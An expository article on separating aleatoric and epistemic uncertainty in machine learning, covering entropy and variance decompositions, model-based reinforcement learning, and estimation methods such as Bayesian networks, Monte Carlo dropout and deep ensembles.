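# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in machine learning and model-based reinforcement learning

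## The two kinds of uncertainty and how they are separated

Machine learning researchers divide the uncertainty in a model's predictions into two kinds. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing the right model, and more data or a better model could reduce it. The distinction is important in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program that chooses actions) plans with a learned model of its surroundings, so errors in the model can lead it to choose bad actions.

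A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses, while another has just come out of a stranger's pocket and may be bent in either direction. A forecaster will give heads a probability of one half on the next toss of either coin. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) expresses this example in terms of $\alpha$, a coin's true chance of heads. For a coin that is certainly fair, all belief sits on $\alpha = 1/2$. For a wholly unfamiliar coin, belief is spread evenly over every value from 0 to 1, and the forecast is the average, $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1/2$, the same as for the fair coin.

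The difference between the two coins reappears with new data. If each coin now lands heads ten times in a row, the forecast for the familiar coin stays at 0.50 to two decimal places, while the forecast for the unfamiliar coin rises to 11/12, or about 0.92. The second forecast comes from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, which gives $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses.

*Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) distinguishes the two kinds by what is unknown. Aleatoric uncertainty is about what a random draw from a distribution will be, while epistemic uncertainty is about which distribution is the relevant one. Epistemic uncertainty can be large even when nothing is random. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili might assign a probability of one half to each answer, and could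 resolve the uncertainty by checking a dictionary.

### Where the words come from

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) defines "aleatoric" as "relating to chance" and "epistemic" as "relating to knowledge". *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) traces both terms to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who in 1975 applied them to two notions of probability that developed between Pascal and Laplace: the stable frequency of an event and a degree of belief.

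Risk analysts later applied the words to the uncertainties in a model rather than to probability itself. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) gave a definition for engineering that depends on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility. Engineers still use the distinction. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, start from the observation that the two often coexist and interact.

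A few machine learning papers used the terms in the early 2010s. According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, the terms became popular after Yarin Gal's 2016 work and Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* The meaning of epistemic uncertainty also narrowed. Gruber and colleagues point out that in the older risk literature, the missing knowledge could be anything about the system's behaviour, including which variables to measure and what class of model to use. For Kendall and Gal, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about a network's parameters, which can be "explained away given enough data". This narrower meaning depends on the often unstated assumption that a deep network is flexible enough to represent the truth, so that only the right weights remain to be found.

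Hüllermeier and Waegeman keep the wider meaning of epistemic uncertainty and divide it into *model uncertainty* and *approximation uncertainty*. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the chosen class of models contains the best possible predictor. Approximation uncertainty is doubt about how close the trained model comes to the best one in that class. More data reduces approximation uncertainty but doesn't help when the class lacks the best possible predictor, so the definition of epistemic uncertainty has to mention a better model as well as more data.

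### Splitting entropy: classification

A classifier usually outputs one probability for each class, and these must add up to 1. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, imagine a network trained only on cats and dogs that receives a photograph of a cactus. The network has to divide all the probability between cat and dog, so it might output 0.15 and 0.85. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the photograph shows a cactus or a cat that looks somewhat like a dog.

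Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires a *second-order distribution*, a distribution over possible predictive distributions. In practice, this is often the spread of predictions across an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained networks. It can also come from a *Bayesian neural network*, which has a probability distribution over its weights, updated by data, instead of a single value for each weight. Each draw from that distribution gives a complete network with its own prediction.

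The usual measure of uncertainty in classification is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, reason as follows. The entropy of the averaged prediction contains everything, both chance and doubt about the weights. Fixing one set of weights removes the doubt about weights, so any entropy left in that network's own prediction must be its estimate of chance. Averaging this leftover entropy over all the plausible networks gives the aleatoric part, and subtraction gives the epistemic part. For an ensemble of $M$ networks with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$:

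$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} p_i\right)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the *mutual information score*, also called BALD. It is never negative, because the entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the average entropy of those distributions.

The examples below apply the formula to pairs of classifiers, each giving a probability for the first of two classes. Entropies are in bits.

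| Predictions | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The top two rows have the same average and the same total. In the second row, each classifier is nearly certain, with an entropy of $-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08$, so almost all of the total comes from their disagreement.

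Mutual information is how much the true label is expected to reveal about which network is right. If one of the two classifiers that gave 0.99 and 0.01 is correct, with equal chances for each, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which one it is. Once the label is known, Bayes' rule changes the odds between them to 99 to 1. This leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so the label has removed 0.92 bits. Where both classifiers gave 0.5, the label is equally likely under each, so it removes no uncertainty.

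The epistemic score can be small even when the forecaster knows nothing about the coin. For the stranger's coin, with belief spread evenly over $\alpha$, the total is 1 bit and the average entropy is $1/(2\ln 2) \approx 0.72$ bits, so the epistemic score is only 0.28 bits. Most of the coins in the spread are themselves fairly random, so a single toss gives little information about which one is being tossed. The names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are in common use for these quantities but are disputed; Bickford Smith and colleagues regard the quantities as estimators that can be very inaccurate.

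### Splitting variance: regression

When the target is a number, the usual measure is variance, and the split is a textbook identity, the law of total variance. Let network $i$ predict a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

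Kendall and Gal use the same expression for networks sampled from a Bayesian neural network. Suppose two networks predict means of 2 and 4, each with a variance of 1. The average variance is 1. The means lie one unit either side of 3, so their variance is also 1, and the total is 2. A direct check on the mixture agrees: the average of $y^2$ is $(5 + 17)/2 = 11$, and $11 - 3^2 = 2$. (The divisor is $M$, not the $M-1$ that statisticians use to estimate a variance from a sample. With $M-1$ the epistemic part would be 2 and the sum would no longer match.)

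Variances are in squared units, which is awkward if the target is a distance or a price. Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots, but the resulting standard deviations do not add up to the total. In the example, each part has a standard deviation of 1, while the total standard deviation is about 1.41.

A network can learn $\sigma_i^2$ without anyone labelling the data with its noise level. Kendall and Gal give the network a second output for the variance and train both outputs on the loss

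$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 .$$

A larger $\sigma^2$ shrinks the squared-error term but raises the logarithm. For an error of fixed size, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared error, so training moves the second output towards the typical squared error for similar inputs. This lets the noise estimate vary from input to input. For example, Kendall and Gal found that aleatoric uncertainty within an image was higher at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera.

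### The line between them depends on the model

The loss above trains the second output to absorb whatever error the first cannot remove, which may include error that isn't random. For example, if $y = x^2$ exactly, with $x$ spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, the best straight-line fit with constant variance is flat at 1/3, and the leftover variance is $1/5 - 1/9 \approx 0.09$. With enough data, every member of an ensemble of such lines will converge to this fit. The decomposition then gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.09 and an epistemic uncertainty of zero, even though $x$ fully determines $y$. Fitting a parabola instead would bring the aleatoric estimate to zero.

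Missing inputs can leave uncertainty that more data cannot reduce, however flexible the class of models is. Suppose a robot slips on one in ten crossings of a corridor, always and only when the floor is wet. Without a moisture sensor, the best possible prediction is a 10% chance of slipping, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, and more crossings will not improve it. With a sensor, the outcome becomes fully predictable, but only after the robot has crossed both a wet floor and a dry one. Until then, the robot's model is uncertain about how moisture affects slipping, and this uncertainty is epistemic because further crossings can remove it.

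Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general case with two overlapping groups of points on a line, which separate once a second feature spreads them over a plane. They add that more features generally mean less aleatoric but more epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model is harder to fit and needs more data. Fakour and colleagues make the same point about this picture, noting that the plane has more empty space than the line.

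Gruber and colleagues argue that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be told apart only relative to a model and a set of data. Even a die roll is a physical process, they observe, and complete measurements of the die's position and motion would determine the number. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the available inputs, and count everything else as epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had made a similar point about engineering models, writing that the distinction has a clear meaning only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

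The assumption about flexible networks is therefore weaker than its frequent use suggests. Gruber and colleagues object that a network's ability to approximate any function justifies ignoring model uncertainty only if all the relevant features are available and measured without error. Many applications don't meet these conditions. The corridor robot, for example, would still slip without warning however large its network was.

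### Reinforcement learning with a learned model

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) and most textbooks, the agent observes a *state* $s$, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an *action* $a$, such as a set of motor commands. It then receives a numerical *reward* $r$ and enters a new state. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

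Rewards can arrive long after the action that led to them. A *value function* gives the expected sum of future rewards under some policy, either from a state, $V(s)$, or from taking a particular action in a state, $Q(s,a)$. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

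A model-based agent first learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state $s$ and action $a$, rather than learning a policy or value function directly from experience. The model is trained by ordinary supervised learning, so the variance can be split in the same way. The predicted variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, such as that caused by a wheel that sometimes slips. Disagreement between several dynamics models reflects epistemic uncertainty and indicates states and actions that the agent has rarely tried.

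The agent uses its model to try out actions without performing them. It feeds the current state and a candidate action into the model, then feeds the predicted next state back in with another action, and so on. The resulting sequence of simulated states and actions is a *rollout*. Every prediction after the first starts from a state the model predicted, so errors can build up. If a model overestimates a speed by 2% at each step and nothing corrects it, the estimate is about 22% too high after ten steps.

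Planning makes matters worse in another way, because a planner looks for the action with the highest predicted reward, and an action can rank highest either because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose there are 100 actions, all truly worth 0, and the model's estimates of their worth have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Although the estimates are unbiased, the highest one will be about 2.5 on average, and the agent that takes that action gets 0. With 1,000 such actions, the highest estimate rises to about 3.2 on average, and the agent still gets 0. Choosing actions that look good only because the agent's dynamics model is wrong about them is called *model exploitation*.

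### Why an agent needs to know which kind it faces

One argument against separating the two kinds of uncertainty is that if an agent must make a single choice now and cannot learn more first, only the averaged prediction bears on that choice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report this as a common Bayesian defence of using a single probability and grant that it holds in such cases. They reply that in many decisions the agent has other options, since it can often wait, decline to choose, or act to gather information.

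The robot, still without its moisture sensor, now has a second corridor available that it has never entered. Half of the models in its ensemble predict no slips there, and the other half predict a slip in 20% of crossings. The average is 10%, the same as for the old corridor, so for a single crossing it makes no difference which corridor the robot takes. By the entropy formula, the new corridor has an epistemic score of 0.11 bits and the old one has a score of 0.

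Suppose the robot makes 100 crossings and a slip only delays it slightly. If it keeps to the old corridor, it should expect 10 slips. Suppose instead that it uses the new corridor until it first slips there, then returns to the old one for the remaining crossings. If the optimistic models are right, it never slips. If the pessimistic models are right, it first slips after about five crossings on average and should expect 9.5 more slips in the other 95, for a total of 10.5. If the two cases are equally likely, it should expect about 5.3 slips, roughly half as many as if it kept to the old corridor. This saving is possible only because experience can remove the uncertainty about the new corridor.

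Depeweg and colleagues tested a version of this in active learning, where a program chooses which data points to have labelled next. On three small problems, they compared choosing by mutual information with choosing by total entropy, and measured the log-likelihood of held-out data after 150 rounds (higher is better). On a curve with uneven noise, mutual information reached −1.79 and total entropy −1.92. On wet-chicken, a simulated system in which the agent is thrown back to the start whenever it goes over one edge, the results were 1.18 and 0.57. On the third problem, they were −2.04 and −2.06, a tie given the error bars. Both measures rose where data was scarce in that problem, so they led to similar choices.

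These are toy problems with five repetitions each, and the split came from one method of approximating the distribution over weights. When Depeweg and colleagues changed a setting of that method, the split stopped agreeing with the slower reference method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In the wet-chicken problem, data was scarcest in one corner, but the epistemic estimate peaked in a different corner, next to the edge where the motion changes abruptly. Complicated behaviour needs more data, so a program relying on a simple count of nearby data points would have gone to the wrong place.

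Both kinds of uncertainty can lead to failure, but the remedies differ. If a slip would break the robot, crossing the old corridor again teaches it nothing that would help, so it has to slow down, take another route or acquire a sensor. More information about the new corridor would help a great deal, but the robot should not get it by slipping. Kendall and Gal mention a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving car's perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that a high uncertainty estimate would likely have averted the crash. This is conjecture, since nobody has rerun the crash with such an estimate, and an estimate of sensor noise alone might well have stayed low.

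An agent can also account for both kinds of uncertainty while it plans. Depeweg and colleagues built a reinforcement learning criterion that penalizes the risk from an inaccurate dynamics model separately from the risk from a noisy environment. Engineers can raise the penalty on model error if they distrust the model, or the penalty on noise if they trust the model but need consistent results.

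## How epistemic uncertainty is estimated

The formulas for splitting entropy and variance need a second-order distribution, and any disagreement within it counts as epistemic uncertainty, whatever the cause. If a programmer added random noise to a network's output and ran the network ten times, the differences between runs would count too. Arguments about a method are therefore mostly about what causes the disagreement. Disagreement that reflects real ignorance should shrink as relevant data accumulate and stay large where there are no data.

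A problem with one unknown weight is enough to check both properties. Suppose $y = wx + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ and the prior on $w$ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. After $n$ observations at $x = 1$, the posterior for $w$ is normal with variance $1/(n+1)$, so the epistemic variance of a prediction at input $x$ is $x^2/(n+1)$. After nine observations, this variance is 0.1 at $x = 1$ and 10 at $x = 10$, far from the data. After 99 observations, it is 0.01 and 1 at the same inputs. Several of the methods below can be applied to this problem, and some of them give badly wrong answers.

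### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network applies the same rule to all of its weights at once. The *prior* $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing data, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. The *likelihood* $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training data $D$. Their product, rescaled so that it sums to 1, is the *posterior* $p(w \mid D)$. The prediction for a new input averages over it:

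$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

The spread of $p(y \mid x, w)$ under the posterior counts as epistemic because it comes from differences between the predictions of networks that the data have not ruled out. This estimate is only as good as the prior, and nobody has real beliefs about the value of an individual weight. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that a prior over weights has meaning only in combination with the network's architecture, which determines the functions that those weights produce.

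The product of prior and likelihood is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, but rescaling it is hard because it requires an integral over every setting. In the one-weight problem the integral has a formula, since a normal prior times a normal likelihood is again normal. No such formula exists for a network, because its output is not linear in its weights. Trying just ten values for each of a million weights would take $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations, so all practical methods use approximations.

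**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** draws samples from the posterior without computing the integral. It treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape that is lower where posterior probability is higher. In each round, the algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the error those steps introduce. Each step needs the gradient of the loss over the entire training set. If the algorithm runs long enough, its samples come from the true posterior. For a new input, one runs every sampled network and applies the entropy or variance formula to their predictions.

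Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran this method with a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 steps. They ran three chains of 290 samples each, about 61 million passes over the training images in total, and discarded the first 50 samples of each chain. The main computation used 512 specialised processors. They recommend the method as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not for everyday use.

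Even this run is not guaranteed to be exact. A standard check compares the variation between chains with the variation inside each chain, and a ratio near 1 means that the chains have found the same distribution. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but it was very large for some individual weights. So the chains give mostly similar predictions despite differing in their weights, which is acceptable if only the predictions matter. Variants of the method that need less computation calculate each gradient on a small batch of data and omit the accept-or-reject step, which biases the samples.

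**Variational inference** replaces sampling with optimisation. One picks a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ and searches it for the member closest to the posterior, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from the posterior can't be computed directly, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

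The first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalises leaving the prior. If the family contains the true posterior, the search can find it exactly, as it would in the one-weight problem. The usual family for networks gives each weight an independent normal distribution, so each weight has two numbers to train instead of one. For a new input, one draws several sets of weights from $q$ and runs the network with each.

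Assuming that weights are independent can make the estimated uncertainty much too small. If two weights have a normal posterior with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the closest independent distribution by this criterion has variances of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, about a fifth of the true values.

**The Laplace approximation**, illustrated in the lecture slides *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, also produces a normal distribution. One trains a network in the ordinary way until it reaches a peak of the posterior, then measures how sharply the log posterior curves downwards in each direction. The inverse of that curvature becomes the covariance of a normal distribution centred on the peak. The variance is large in directions where the weights can change without worsening the fit. The method needs only one training run and can start from an already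 trained network. However, the full curvature matrix for a million weights has $10^{12}$ entries, so large networks need a further approximation that keeps only part of it.

Both methods place all their probability in one region of weight space. Izmailov and colleagues examined the posterior on a plane through three samples from a single Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain. The samples lay in what looked like three separate peaks, which a single normal distribution cannot represent.

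### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Normally, all units are active during prediction. Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch off random units during prediction, runs the same input through the network many times, and uses the variance of the outputs as its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It is popular largely because it requires only one training run and, if the network already uses dropout, no change to the architecture.

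*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) made the case for calling this variance epistemic. It treats the random masks as a variational family, in which each draw from $q$ is a set of weight matrices with some columns set to zero. It shows that training with dropout in effect minimises the divergence between $q$ and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places a distribution directly on functions.

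Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop note, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that the resulting spread does not necessarily shrink as more data are collected. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) and *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) later corrected an algebra error in the note. The objection still holds under their corrected formulas, which agree with each other.

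The argument uses a network so simple that it only estimates an average. Its output is the sum of $K$ weights, and dropout removes each weight with probability $r$. If the data have mean $\bar y$, the weights that minimise the squared error give the output a variance of

$$\frac{K\,r(1-r)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-r)+r\big)^2}.$$

The formula includes neither the number of observations nor the noise in the data. Verdoja and Kyrki trained such a network with $K = 500$ on 3,200 observations centred on 10. With $r = 0.2$, the formula gives 0.050 whether the noise has a standard deviation of 1 or 10. In training they measured 0.058 and 0.076, respectively. The true uncertainty about an average of 3,200 observations is the noise variance divided by 3,200, which is 0.0003 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The dropout estimate is therefore more than 150 times too large in the first case and only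 by luck roughly right in the second.

The $\bar y^2$ in the formula is also odd, because it makes the variance depend on the choice of measurement scale. Recording a temperature of 20 °C as 293 K raises the variance by a factor of about 215, even though the data contain the same information. Verdoja and Kyrki saw the spread grow with the size of the output in larger, nonlinear networks as well. When they let the last layer of one such network add a learned constant, training on a noisy flat line set the constant to the line's value and the other weights to zero, which removed the uncertainty completely.

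Verdoja and Kyrki conclude from their experiments that the amount of data has no effect on the dropout spread, but they never varied it for a given network, so this conclusion rests on the formula. Osband and colleagues prove that, for any architecture with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on the weights, training on many copies of a dataset gives the same dropout distribution as training on one, because the training loss is an average and copying every data point leaves it unchanged. They call the result "somewhat contrived", since real data don't arrive as copies. They also trained a small nonlinear network on increasing amounts of data, and its dropout spread failed to converge, while that of a bootstrapped ensemble did.

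Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that the dropout rate has to fall to zero as the data grow without limit, so it should not be held fixed. Earlier users had searched for a good rate by training one network per candidate value. This takes a lot of computation for large networks and is nearly useless in reinforcement learning, where the data grow with every episode and the search would have to be repeated each time. *Concrete Dropout* instead learns the rate by gradient descent along with the weights. A unit that is either on or off gives no gradient for the rate, so the method replaces the on-off switch with a smooth approximation that takes values between 0 and 1 and is nearly always close to one end.

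The training objective includes a term that pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5, where the switching is most random, and divides that term by the number of data points. The term dominates when there is little data, but as the dataset grows, fitting the data matters more and the rate falls. On points scattered around the line $y = 2x + 8$, the learned rates were near 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty also fell.

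That answers the objection about the direction of change, but not the question of how fast it happens. A straight line has only two unknowns, and 10,000 points determine them almost perfectly, yet the network was still dropping at least a fifth of its units. Osband and colleagues point out that learning the dropout rates does not guarantee how fast the approximation improves. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) warns of another weakness, that dropout can fail to reproduce the full predictive distribution for inputs far from the data because the masks cover too few of the possible weights.

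### Ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced *deep ensembles* in 2017. A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random initial weights. Each network outputs class probabilities, or a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's prediction is the equally weighted mixture of its members' predictions. To estimate epistemic uncertainty for a new input, one runs all the members and measures how much their predictions differ. Ten members require ten times as much computation as one network, both to train and to run, although they can train in parallel. If the networks are dynamics models that each predict a mean and a variance for the next state, the ensemble is called a *probabilistic ensemble*.

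This disagreement counts as epistemic only if networks with different starting points end up agreeing where the data constrain them and differing elsewhere. Nothing in the procedure ensures that they differ elsewhere. In the one-weight problem, the squared error has a single minimum, so after one observation every member arrives at the same $w$. Ensemble disagreement is then zero at $x=1$ and also at $x=10$, where the correct variance is 50. Neural networks have many minima and don't fail so completely, but the spread still reflects only training-seed variance. In *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) criticize many second-order methods for leaving out the variation that would come from a different training set.

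A *bootstrap ensemble* is meant to include that variation. Each member trains on its own resampled dataset, made by drawing $n$ points at random with replacement from the original $n$, so some points may appear more than once and others not at all. On the one-weight problem with nine observations, the spread at $x=1$ averages 0.099, close to the correct 0.1. With a single observation, however, every resampled dataset is the same, and the spread is 0 when it should be 0.5.

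A bootstrap can only reproduce variation that is already in the data. Osband and colleagues demonstrate this with small networks trained on eleven points, where every target is zero except the rightmost. To the right of the data, the bootstrapped members' predictions diverge because only some members were trained on the last point. To the left, every resampled dataset contains only zeros, so all members predict zero with almost no disagreement, even far from the data. A plain ensemble was close to certain on both sides. Similarly, if an agent has never received a reward, all members of its bootstrapped ensemble will predict that there are no rewards anywhere.

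As a remedy, Osband and colleagues propose *randomised prior functions*, which build disagreement into the ensemble from the start. Each member is the sum of two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on slightly perturbed data so that the sum fits the targets. Where there are data, the trainable network must therefore cancel the fixed one. Away from the data, training doesn't enforce this cancellation. The trainable network extrapolates in a way that depends on its architecture, and because each member has a different fixed network, the members' predictions diverge.

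In the one-weight problem this procedure gives the exact answer. Let a member's fixed weight $a$ be a draw from the prior, and let $m$ be the average of its observations after adding fresh noise of variance 1 to each. The member trains a second weight $b$ to minimise the squared error of $a + b$ plus a penalty of $b^2$. The solution is

$$a + b = \frac{a + n m}{n+1},$$

and its variance across members is $(1+n)/(n+1)^2 = 1/(n+1)$, the posterior variance found by Bayes' rule. With no data it is 1, the variance of the prior. Osband and colleagues prove the same for any linear model with normal noise and a normal prior.

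The penalty on $b$ is essential. Without it, $b$ would equal $m - a$ after the first observation, so the fixed weight would cancel out of the sum at every input and the ensemble would have no prior. More generally, the data points alone must not be enough for the trainable network to learn the fixed one and cancel it everywhere. This is plausible but unproven for deep networks, and Osband and colleagues describe their linear result as a sanity check. The user also has to choose the scale of the fixed networks' outputs. In a task where an agent had to swing up a pole, agents with small priors settled early on doing nothing, while large priors took more data to override.

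A second version drops the fixed network and instead penalizes each member for moving its weights away from random starting values. It is equally exact for linear models but did much worse with deep networks. The paper's hypothesis is that a penalty on a huge number of weights has little control over the few outputs that matter.

### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

The 2017 paper on deep ensembles gave no Bayesian derivation, and for some years researchers commonly described the method as a non-Bayesian alternative to variational inference. Wilson and Izmailov dispute this description. In their view, Bayesian inference in a network aims to compute the prediction averaged over the posterior, and approximating the posterior accurately is only a means to that end. Two settings of the weights that produce nearly the same function contribute little more to this average than one of them would.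 A variational approximation draws all its samples from one valley of the loss, where the functions are similar. Ensemble members come from different valleys and differ more, so a handful of them may approximate the average more closely.

Wilson and Izmailov also argue that deep ensembles converge like a Bayesian posterior, because they retrain a single architecture. This answers a standard objection that ensembling and Bayesian averaging are different in kind. According to that objection, Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one hypothesis is right and converges on it as data arrive, while some ensembles combine their members into a richer model and never converge in that way. In a toy regression problem, Wilson and Izmailov compared 50 ensemble members and a variational approximation against a reference of 200 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains. Between clusters of data, the ensemble's spread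 resembled the reference, while the variational method was extremely overconfident, and taking more samples from it did not help.

Izmailov and colleagues compared each method with the Hamiltonian reference on CIFAR-10. They measured how often the two picked the same class and the total variation between their class probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, so a lower value means a closer match.

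| Method | Same top class as the reference | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (one chain against the other two) | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Small-batch sampling, closest variant | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Small-batch sampling, standard | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

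The ensemble is closer to the reference than variational inference, which is generally accepted as a Bayesian method. (Izmailov and colleagues also write that the ensemble does better than standard small-batch sampling on total variation, but their figures show it doing slightly worse.) These measures compare only averaged predictions. As with the two coins, the same average can come from members that agree or from members that disagree, so the table doesn't show whether an ensemble's *disagreement* matches the posterior's.

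*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes a deep ensemble as an approximation that replaces the posterior with equally weighted points, one at each peak that training found. The true posterior would weight each peak by the probability around it, including its width, whereas an ensemble weights it by how often training ends there, which depends on the optimiser.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further and claim that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data. This prior is a mixture of point masses. The prior that makes the data most probable puts all its probability on the weights that fit best, and if several settings fit equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The result is legitimate, but the "prior" is fixed by the same data that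 are then used to update it. It gives zero probability to every function that training did not find, so it doesn't specify how much the members' predictions should differ where there are no data, which randomised priors do.

There is also reason to doubt that ensembles' resemblance to the posterior explains why they work well. On corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, the Hamiltonian reference classified 70.9% correctly and the ensemble 77.0%. On clean images, the reference classified 89.6% correctly and the ensemble 88.5%. If closeness to the posterior explained the ensemble's accuracy, the posterior itself should not have been six points less accurate on the corrupted images.

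The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Wilson and Izmailov make a good case that ensembles approximate the Bayesian *average* better than several methods with "Bayesian" in their names. That doesn't make an ensemble's spread a posterior spread, and the one-weight problem is a counterexample. Results on toy problems with neural networks also differ. Wilson and Izmailov's ensemble spread out between its clusters of data, but the plain ensemble that Osband and colleagues trained on eleven points hardly spread at all. Whether members disagree away from the data seems to depend on the architecture, the starting weights and the dataset, and users can't predict it from the theory of ensembles.

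### Single-network methods

Running many networks for every prediction is too slow for some uses, so several methods try to get an epistemic estimate from one.

*Evidential networks* output a second-order distribution directly. In classification, the network gives each class a positive number $\alpha_k$. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. Their ratios give the average prediction, and their total serves as a measure of evidence. With two classes, outputs of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict one half. The first spreads belief evenly over all possible probabilities, as in the example of the stranger's coin, and has an epistemic score of 0.28 bits. The second concentrates belief near one half and scores about 0.007 bits. Scoring a new input takes one pass through the network, and the formulas for the score are exact.

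The training labels do not record how much evidence the network should report. The method therefore assumes that the loss function can produce the right total indirectly, usually with the help of a penalty that favours low evidence. Jiménez and colleagues cite several analyses in which this penalty largely determines the resulting estimates, making them meaningful only relative to one another.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) develops a related method, a random-set network that scores *sets* of classes as well as single classes. If the network assigns 0.2 to "cat", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.5 to "cat or dog", the probability of a cat is between 0.2 and 0.7, and the width of that interval is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Ten classes form 1,013 sets of two or more, so the network uses only a selection of them, 20 in one experiment.

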